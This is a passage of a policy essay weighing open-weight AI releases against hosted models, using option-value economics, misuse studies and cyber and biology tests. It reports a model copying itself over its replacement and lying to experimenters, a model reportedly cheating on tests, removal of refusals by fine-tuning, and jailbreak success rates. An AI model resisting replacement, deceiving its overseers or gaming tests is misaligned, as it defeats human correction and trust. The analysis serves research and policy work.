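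Krikorian compares this to farmers who bought tractors but could not repair them freely because the manufacturer controlled the software. A company might similarly own its copy of a model and be able to replace it in an afternoon, but be unable to leave the supplier whose harness holds two years of its instructions, records and connections to other programs. He advises developers to use open harnesses, keep the accumulated memory in a portable format, and have a second model ready.

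Mozilla has an interest in this argument, but the comparison is apt. The interoperable systems that Ramaswamy and Perault want public agencies to demand would help even users of closed models. Harnesses are also much easier to replace than models, because a small team can write one without a data center.

Distribution is another point of control. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Krikorian counts two million open models on the site. The company that sells most of the chips for running models will own the main place where people get them. Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep models available for download, because more users means more demand for chips. But the US government can put pressure on Nvidia, an American company that needs its permission to sell its best chips in some countries.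 If the site's policy changed, existing copies of models would survive, but a little-known new developer might find it harder to reach users.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024) that even the most open AI system does not by itself produce fair competition or democratic control. They examined the resources needed to create and use a large AI system, including data, human labor, software frameworks and computing power, and found that a few large companies dominate most of them. Openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, they wrote, but it can also strengthen large companies, because outside developers who build on a company's free software improve it at no cost to the company and learn to work in its way.

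The hardware figures for Kimi K3 support much of this. Yet open models can benefit users even if the industry stays concentrated. A bank that holds a usable open model can switch to it if its supplier doubles the price or an official cuts off its access, even if the bank couldn't train a rival to GPT-5.5. Because the supplier knows the bank can leave, the open model may restrain the supplier even if the bank never uses it.

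The strength of this restraint in practice is less certain. Nagle and Yue estimated that users would have to spend between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if open models disappeared. This benefit is small compared with what they think users could save by choosing open models more often. They also found developers staying with closed models even when an open one was better and cheaper. Nagle suggests several reasons, including the cost of switching and trust in established companies. A supplier will not worry much about losing customers who have never tested an alternative, which makes Krikorian's advice to keep a second model in working order important.

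Published weights also become a weaker fallback over time if nobody publishes a successor. A model that is four months behind the frontier today will be sixteen months behind in a year, and the bank will be less and less willing to switch to it.

### Dissidents, governments and plotters

The case for letting people run models privately is easiest to see where governments persecute their opponents. Alex Gladstein, who has spent two years with the Human Rights Foundation helping activists use AI, argues for it in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026). He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who must plan a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a spy or a corrupt employee might steal them, and a government might demand them. She may also be unable to open a paid account,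 because that usually requires a credit card from a trusted bank. If she runs a downloaded model instead, her plans can stay on her laptop.

Gladstein reports that activists have already used AI agents to build tools for organizing protests more securely, helping the families of jailed dissidents and communicating when the internet is down. But he admits that local AI is still at an early stage. Models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the personal agents he thinks activists need.

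He also says nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. A government can block the site, as China has done, but blocking works poorly against small models because somebody can carry a 20-gigabyte file across a border on a memory stick and copy it for friends. Nobody can recall the file, which is a great advantage for these users.

Their governments can download the same models. A security ministry could use thousands of copies to read intercepted messages and pick out likely organizers, work that once required many loyal officials. China has its own developers and would gain little from an American release, but a smaller dictatorship might gain a great deal, because no supplier could refuse to serve it or cut it off after a massacre. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans shows that a company that hosts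 its own models can restrict how a government uses them, at least for a while.

Gladstein's best answer is that a government can often buy surveillance tools or pressure a local company into building them, while the dissident has few other ways to get private help from AI. She also does not need to match the ministry's computing power to keep one plan secret. This argument is persuasive for models that run on a laptop, but much less so for a model the size of Kimi K3, which a ministry can run in large numbers and a dissident cannot run at home. Large models help her indirectly, since developers can distill smaller ones from them. But a developer could also publish the small model and keep the large one private, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer in August.

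The supply of new open-weight models is less secure than the copies people have already downloaded. Gladstein writes that when Jensen Huang briefly left Nvidia in 2026, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights might dwindle. Activists who rely on new releases have reason to worry if that support depends so heavily on one executive.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that openness would mostly do good in the short term and might make it less likely that a small group would monopolize the benefits of AI. He worried most about the period just before someone builds superintelligence. If openness lets rivals follow closely behind the leader, the leader cannot slow down for safety without losing first place. Spreading power among developers could then lead all of them to take more risks.

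Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness that people often treat as one. Sharing source code or scientific discoveries can intensify a race, but he thought sharing safety methods and being open about a project's goals were probably good in both the short and long term. A laboratory can let outsiders examine its plans without releasing its model.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, deals directly with the seizure of power. It raises the same concern as Buterin, that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The report identifies three main dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. A small group could have sole access to abilities useful for a coup, such as superior planning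 or hacking.

Publishing weights helps most with sole access, because the group's opponents can get a comparable model, though only after the usual lag. If Davidson and his co-authors are right that AI may improve very quickly once it can do AI research, a lead of six months might be decisive. Publishing helps less with hidden loyalties. Outsiders can test a published model freely, but nobody has a reliable way to find a well-hidden instruction among trillions of weights, and a group planning a coup would be unlikely to publish the version it meant to use.

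Publishing weights probably increases the risk from AI that is openly loyal to one person. A developer can train its hosted model to refuse to help with a coup and can watch for attempts to get around the refusal. But a general with a downloaded copy and a few skilled engineers can remove the refusal and train the model to obey him.

Davidson et al. recommend sharing powerful AI among several institutions that can check one another. A legislature or a court could then have the frontier model on the same day as the president. A published model would reach them months later and would also be available to the general.

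## Irreversibility: the value of being able to undo a release

The general would also keep his copy if the publisher later regretted the release. Many AI safety researchers consider this permanence a central reason to keep the weights of the most capable models private, at least for a time.

The irreversibility argument applies even if nobody has shown that a particular model is dangerous. On the day of release, nobody knows everything a model can do or everything people will do with it, so a serious harm may come to light only months later. A developer that has kept the weights can then withdraw the model, or publish the weights if the model turns out to be safe, but publishing them at the start gives up both options.

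The ability to withdraw a model is therefore valuable on the day of release, before anyone knows whether they will need it. It is worth having even if no harm ever appears, just as fire insurance is worth having in a year without a fire. But the argument alone does not show how much the ability is worth, or whether publishing would have been worth more.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists worked out this reasoning for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied development that permanently destroys a natural area. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

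A forest example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. A government can clear a forest for farming now, or keep it for one period and then decide. Keeping it for both periods is worth 320 if the forest turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 either way.

Suppose both outcomes are equally likely. A planner who leaves the forest standing for now, but must decide today whether to clear it later, can expect 190 from keeping it (the average of 320 and 60) or 140 from clearing it. A planner who can wait for the facts will keep the forest in the good case, for 320, and clear it in the bad case, for 140, which averages 230. The option value is the difference between 230 and 190, or 40.

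Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which in terms of the forest is:

option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the value of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the value of choosing before. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns the facts can always stick to the original plan. In the forest example, clearing the land today makes sense only if it is worth more than 230. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would clear it for anything above 190.

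Option value arises only if the planner can learn something by waiting, and even then it can be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Safety researchers who appeal to option value still have to estimate its size.

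### The argument applied to AI

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They expect this to change for some highly capable models, which they think developers should not publish, "at least not initially." They write that a release has no "undo" function, but such models might become safe to publish later, once society has better defenses.

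They give several reasons why harm may appear late. A developer tests a model before release, but users then retrain it, connect it to other software and give it tasks that nobody tested. AutoGPT, for example, was a program that let OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pursue a goal through many steps by writing their own follow-up instructions. OpenAI hosted those models, so it could watch how people used them. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened when people fine-tuned a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

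Seger and colleagues also explain why users may refuse a fix. An update to ordinary software usually fixes a flaw that could harm the user, yet many developers who build on open-source software fail to install updates. A safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, which gives people who want that ability a reason to keep the old version. These include people who use an image generator to make nude art, and especially criminals.

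Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, reached a similar view despite having long supported open source. His July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* compares publishing the most advanced systems with publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He grants that people can also get past the safeguards of hosted models. But he thinks attacks on open models are much easier to find, and a developer that discovers a new attack cannot fix the copies it has released.

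At the time, Bengio thought publishing weights might still do more good than harm for safety, because academics could study the models and none seemed powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. By April 2026, he was warning that open models could eventually become a greater danger than Anthropic's Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*).

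In a statement of July 27, 2026, which Anthropic published in response to the open letter on open weights, Dario Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks open models may carry a higher risk of misuse, partly because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the results should show whether open ones are riskier.

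Tests before release will catch some harms, but the argument from irreversibility is about the ones they miss. If testers wrongly pass a hosted model, its developer can correct the mistake later. An open model with the same abilities should arguably have to pass a stricter test, because its release can't be undone. Amodei does not ask for a stricter test for open models, although his company would benefit commercially from one.

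A flaw in a model's goals would be especially awkward to discover after release. Training can give a model aims that its developer did not intend, and a capable model might behave well whenever it detects a test. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described a controlled experiment in which a model found files saying that a new version would replace it. The model copied itself over the new version and then gave the experimenters a false account of what had happened. A developer that found this tendency in a hosted model could take the model offline, but if the model had been published, everyone running a copy would have to take precautions. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* warns that some will take none.

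### A ten-period example

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the argument and what could overturn it. Suppose a developer must choose between hosting a new model and publishing its weights, and the choice lasts for ten periods. Publishing brings society 1 more unit of benefit per period than hosting, or 10 in all. There is also a 10 percent chance that the model causes 20 units of harm per period, which people discover at the end of period 1.

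If the developer hosts the model, it withdraws it after that discovery. The harm costs 20 once, so the expected cost is 10 percent of 20, or 2. If the developer has published the weights, the harm continues for all ten periods and costs 200, so the expected cost is 20. The ability to recall the model is therefore worth 18. Publishing adds 10 in benefit and 18 in expected harm, which makes hosting better by 8. (This ignores what users lose when the developer withdraws a hosted model. They might have to go back to an older one.)

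In nine cases out of ten, the developer never uses the switch. Publishing would then have been better by 10, and people looking back might reasonably feel that they had given up that benefit for nothing. In the tenth case, publishing would have been worse by 170.

Now suppose a rival publishes an equally capable model with the same flaw after period 2. From period 3 onward, the public gets the benefit and the harm whatever the first developer does. Publishing first adds only 2 units of benefit, from periods 1 and 2, and 2 units of expected harm, from period 2, so the two choices are now equally good.

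The same calculation can include the abuse feared in the power-concentration argument. Let q be the probability of lasting abuse of the central switch, causing harm of 20 in each of periods 2 to 10, or 180 in total. If publishing would prevent this abuse, its expected benefit is 10 + 180q, and its extra expected harm is 18. Publishing is better when 180q is more than 8, or q is above about 4.4 percent.

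| Case | What publishing adds | Extra expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 18 | Hosting, by 8 |
| A rival publishes after period 2 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 4.4 percent chance of lasting abuse | 10 + 8 | 18 | Equal |
| 10 percent chance of lasting abuse | 10 + 18 | 18 | Publishing, by 10 |

The result depends on three disputed estimates: how likely a serious late discovery is, whether somebody else will publish anyway, and how likely lasting abuse of a central switch is. Small changes in these estimates can reverse it. If the chance of harm is 5 percent instead of 10, the extra expected harm falls to 9 and publishing is the better choice even if the switch is never abused. If the chance is 20 percent, publishing is better only if the probability of abuse exceeds 14.4 percent. Nobody can measure any of these probabilities to within a few percentage points, so two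 careful people can agree on every step of the argument and still reach opposite conclusions.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

So far, the developer in the example has chosen only once, but a developer that hosts a model can still publish it later, just as the planner who keeps the forest can still clear it. Suppose the developer hosts the model for period 1 and then publishes it unless a harm has appeared. The public has a 90 percent chance of getting nine periods of benefit, so the expected benefit is 8.1, with no extra expected harm. This is 8.1 better than hosting forever and 16.1 better than publishing at once.

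Waiting also protects well against abuse of the switch, because publishing in period 2 is usually soon enough to prevent it. Publishing at once would be better only if q were above about 89 percent. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a much stronger argument against never publishing than against a short delay.

These results assume that one period of hosting reveals every harm that publication would reveal. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption. In their model, information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land.

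This may be only partly true of AI, since some dangers appear only when outsiders fine-tune the weights. Advocates of open models add that public scrutiny finds flaws sooner, and Bengio said in his 2025 talk that his research group benefits from open-weight models. If it took five periods rather than one to discover the harm in a hosted model, recall would be worth 10 instead of 18, and hosting and publishing would be equally good in the basic case. If nobody ever discovered the harm, recall would be worth nothing.

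Public scrutiny is less useful once a model can't be recalled. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a published model can warn its users and help other developers avoid the same mistake, but cannot stop someone who wants to exploit the flaw. To get some of the benefit of scrutiny before a model is published, Bengio would give trustworthy researchers controlled access, with technical measures that prevent them from taking the code away.

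Waiting can also do harm, some of it irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may prove wasted, but a government that waits for better science cannot undo the warming that happens in the meantime. Similarly, if a published model would have helped a water company repair its software, the company may be attacked while the release is delayed.

Bengio accepts that caution may mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, but he thinks the delay is worthwhile if the alternative is a risk that everyone dies or loses their freedom. This argument is convincing for extreme risks but much less so for moderate ones. Delaying the publication of a model's weights usually does less harm than delaying the model itself, because most people can use the hosted version while they wait. The delay most hurts people who cannot send their data to another company.

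### Theft and rival publishers

Developers can lose control of weights they never meant to publish. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within a week somebody had put the weights online for anyone to download. Opponents of closed models question the value of being able to recall a model when theft can make its weights as permanently available as publication would.

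The risk of theft lowers the value of recall, but only a high risk would make public release the better choice. Suppose thieves take the weights as soon as the developer starts hosting the model, keep the benefits to themselves, and do all the harm that a public release would have done. In the basic case, hosting is still better than release unless the chance of such a theft exceeds about 44 percent. Many thefts would do less harm, since a spy agency would have little reason to share its copy with ordinary criminals. Bengio draws the more natural conclusion that developers need much stronger security as their models become more capable.

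Rival publishers are a more serious problem for the case for recall. Seger and colleagues say that whether a publication helps attackers depends partly on "counterfactual possession", meaning how likely attackers are to get the same thing anyway. If each period in the example lasts three months, the rival's model arrives after six, so the first developer's restraint delays attackers by only a few months. Six months is close to recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

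But the example pessimistically assumes that the rival publishes a model with the same flaw even though people discover the harm after period 1. If the rival responds to the discovery by holding its model back, the extra expected harm from publishing first returns to 18, while the extra benefit is only 2.8. Hosting is then better by 15.2, so restraint can be valuable because it gives others a chance to see the danger before they publish.

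*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives reasons to doubt that developers would act on evidence of danger, at least when the danger comes from a model's own goals. A company might not report an alarming result, researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as serious evidence, and some developers are deeply committed to openness. According to the post, if even one developer keeps releasing powerful models, the others' restraint does little to reduce the total risk.

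But every developer can use this reasoning. Each can truthfully say that its release adds little because someone else would have published a similar model, yet together these releases make the dangerous ability permanently available. A common rule could prevent this, but it would have to apply worldwide. According to the same post, governments would probably have less than a year between the first warning sign in a closed model and the release of an open model with the same abilities. To stop people from using copies already in circulation, governments would need severe penalties for possession and extensive surveillance, which the post does not recommend. Trying to reverse a release could therefore create the kind of central power that many advocates of open weights fear.

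### Acting after the first serious harm

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects governments to eventually restrict open weights, but he would not campaign for restrictions now. He explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that this is partly because he values open models, which he thinks could determine whether people live as free yeomen or corporate serfs if AI becomes central to the economy.

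The rest of his argument is political. He observes that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demand drastic action once one has begun. Safety advocates who push for early restrictions on open weights would therefore use up their goodwill and probably lose. He would save that effort for dangers where the first warning comes too late, such as an AI takeover. A superintelligent AI planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years.

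Alexander expects criminal hacking to give more warning. He accepts that open models might help criminals do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. He thinks the same is probably true of bioterrorism, which worries him more. Most people who attempt it are bad at it, and the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of incidents killed no one. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so someone will kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and the government will panic and ban everything.

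Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between a twofold and a thousandfold increase. This risk depends on how that interval compares with the usual time between attempts. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and the interval lasts one year, the chance that no attempt will provide a warning is about 61 percent. With one attempt a month on average, it is practically zero. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

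His reply about hacking is persuasive as a prediction of when politicians will act, but less reassuring about what their action could achieve. A ban would affect only later releases, as would Zuckerberg's change of strategy if harmful examples appeared. Society would have to live permanently with every earlier model, including any released after the one that helped the attacker but before the ban. Investigators would also have to establish, without records from the developer, that an open model had helped the attacker.

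Özcan and colleagues disagree. They warn that people may notice a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused it, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Alexander would not deny this, but he doubts that anyone can persuade governments to act sooner, and he thinks the benefits of open weights justify giving their defenders a chance to prove him wrong.

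### When concentrated power is permanent

The case for keeping options open can also support publication. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, a legal paper on precaution, recommends that regulators pay for the option to prevent an irreversible harm later, but warns that a problem sometimes has irreversible harms on all sides. One example is the main fear in Amodei's statement, that an authoritarian government will use AI to achieve permanent military superiority. He considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the government's models have open weights.

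Bengio also worries about permanent power in democracies. He expects the rising cost of training to leave very few organizations able to build the most advanced systems, giving them immense power. When Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos, he objected that private individuals should not be deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else. He wants such organizations to be required to include a range of outside interests in their governance and accept public scrutiny, with an agency overseeing their decisions. In the example, he is trying to reduce q, the probability of lasting abuse, while keeping the 18 units that recall is worth. If his reforms cut q from 10 percent to 3 percent, hosting would become the better choice again.

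Publishing may also prevent less abuse than the example assumes, because the developer still has newer and better models. If publishing prevents only half of the 180 units of damage, it is the better choice only when the probability of abuse exceeds about 8.9 percent, instead of 4.4 percent.

The economists' model also assumes, as in the forest example, that one planner learns the facts, makes the choice and cares about the public's interests. With AI, the public may learn that a company is abusing its position, but only the company can publish the weights, and it has no reason to do so if secrecy keeps it in power. The option to publish later could therefore disappear when the public most needs it, unless an outsider such as a court or regulator can require publication and the company is not yet powerful enough to refuse.

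## Misuse: what attackers and defenders gain from open models

The value of being able to recall a model also depends on how much harm people would do with a downloaded copy. Some of that harm would happen anyway, because a criminal can use a search engine, an older model or a hosted chatbot instead. The rest, which the release itself adds, is called marginal risk.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the risk of misuse. Some of its 25 authors work at several universities, and others at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, which have all supported open models.

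### Six steps applied to two threats

The table applies the steps to one cyber threat and one biological threat. The cyber column follows the paper's analysis from early 2024. The paper covers biology only briefly, so the biology column goes further.

| Step | A criminal uses a model to find flaws in software | A novice uses a model to build a virus from its published genetic sequence |
|---|---|---|
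| 1. Describe the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to states | One person or a small group with little laboratory experience |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers have long had automatic tools for finding flaws | Much of the information is online, but the laboratory work is difficult |
| 3. Existing defenses | Layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | Control of dangerous materials, checks on orders for DNA, vaccines |
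| 4. Evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no criminals who had succeeded at this with open models | Two early studies found no significant advantage over the internet |
| 5. Ease of new defenses | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Slow, because vaccines and equipment have to reach people |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | Hands-on skill remains a major obstacle |

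Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little to this cyber threat at the time, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Users of open image models had already made vast numbers of these images. Many of the models also run on a phone or laptop, so the researchers thought it was no longer feasible to stop the models from spreading.

They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. Those six studies may still be right, but they cannot show by themselves that open models have made people less safe.

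How much an open model adds to the risk of misuse depends heavily on what it is compared with. A downloaded model that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds nothing to what the internet already offers. The same model may add more risk than a hosted one, because a host can watch for misuse. But this helps only if the host can recognize misuse, which can be hard because someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may well be the program's owner.

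The marginal risk paper acknowledges that its framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers. The second limitation is a problem for anyone who cites marginal risk in reply to the irreversibility argument, which is largely about unforeseen harms.

### How well safeguards survive publication

Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can remove nearly all of an open model's refusals of dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to almost zero. The altered model did about as well as before on general tests, so an attacker would lose little general capability.

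Some recent open models hardly need altering to be misused. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its tests of two leading Chinese models. Their safeguards seldom got in the way, and AISI got past the few refusals it met. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking without refusing when AISI and its American counterpart tested it together.

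Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released in August. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. But the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. Amazon's discovery in June also showed that a less simple technique could get past Anthropic's safeguards.

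Anthropic could at least respond to that technique by adding a new classifier for all its users, but Z.ai cannot add one to downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

A developer learns little about the risk of publishing a model by testing only the original version if attackers can retrain it. OpenAI therefore tried to make test versions of gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version in biology and another in hacking.

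The biology version was trained on specialized material and taught to research questions on the web. It improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

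Training in hacking achieved much less. The researchers used 264 puzzles from security competitions, but the model remained behind o3. Neither model succeeded without hints in simulated networks that required a series of steps. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and had little to do with security knowledge.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached the company's "High" level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights after this review.

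This is a much better test than counting refusals, although the company was judging a product it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons a real attacker might do better, including their own small training set and simple software tools. But they may also have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because they did not retrain the rival open models.

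Their most important warning is that if developers assess only marginal risk, comparing each model with the last one published, a series of small increases can lead to a very dangerous model. If each release makes attackers 5 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the attackers' chances have risen by 63 percent. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

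### How far open models lag in hacking

By 2026, open models had become much better at hacking. In July, AISI used two kinds of test to compare Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. V4-Pro was five months behind.

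The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. AISI considers this evidence weaker than the results from the short tasks because it used only a few networks, and none had defenders trying to stop the attack.

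Together, the results give a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not optimize its setup for them. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which matches the result on AISI's short tasks. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Those models had improved greatly in April, and AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures how soon open models would match that improvement.

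CAISI gave Kimi K3, whose weights came out at the end of July, a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder put the average of the leading American models at 76.2 percent.

### GLM-5.3

In August, Z.ai introduced its next model, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it ranked behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, among the models it compared. Z.ai recognized the danger and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and then published them.

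Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but given only to selected defenders. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed at all of those tasks.

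The researchers also worked with the model to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working attack from published information about two flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. All these tests ran on isolated machines.

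Anthropic has reasons to stress the dangers of a cheaper rival, so outside evidence is useful. Fasano and colleagues cite a September 17 assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found it less impressive in longer attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

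Irregular found another reason for caution about such scores when it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, a method that may not help much with unfamiliar software. Closed models do this too. Memory of the original code cannot easily explain the unreported flaws that Anthropic's researchers found, because that code already contained them.

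AISI's and Irregular's results suggest that open models catch up sooner on single tasks than on long attacks. GLM-5.3 may therefore already be quite useful to a criminal who can do the rest of an attack himself, but less useful to one who wants it to carry out the whole break-in.

The delay has some value for defenders. Fasano and colleagues write that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became available to others. But finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it, and many organizations did not have early access.

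### The biology trial

Tests of biological knowledge are a poor guide to what a person could do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory performance directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

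Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received training only in safety and, before the groups were formed, in the general use of AI models. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

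Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference easily due to chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent, but this could also be chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because videos show what to do with one's hands.

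The result offers limited reassurance about those models and those users. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of people with it to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them.

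The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attack harder. But an attacker could have more training than the participants, more than eight weeks, or a friend who knows some biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, partly funded the trial, though the researchers write that funders had no authority over the design.

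The 2025 trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models released before July 2025, which often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology models have since reduced such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting them. Nobody has published a comparable trial with such models, and the 2025 results suggest that a model with good test scores may still not turn novices into competent virologists.

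None of the models in the trial had open weights. If open models trail by four to seven months in biology, as they roughly do elsewhere, people could download comparable models by early 2026. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the trial is better evidence about open models released around then than about later ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

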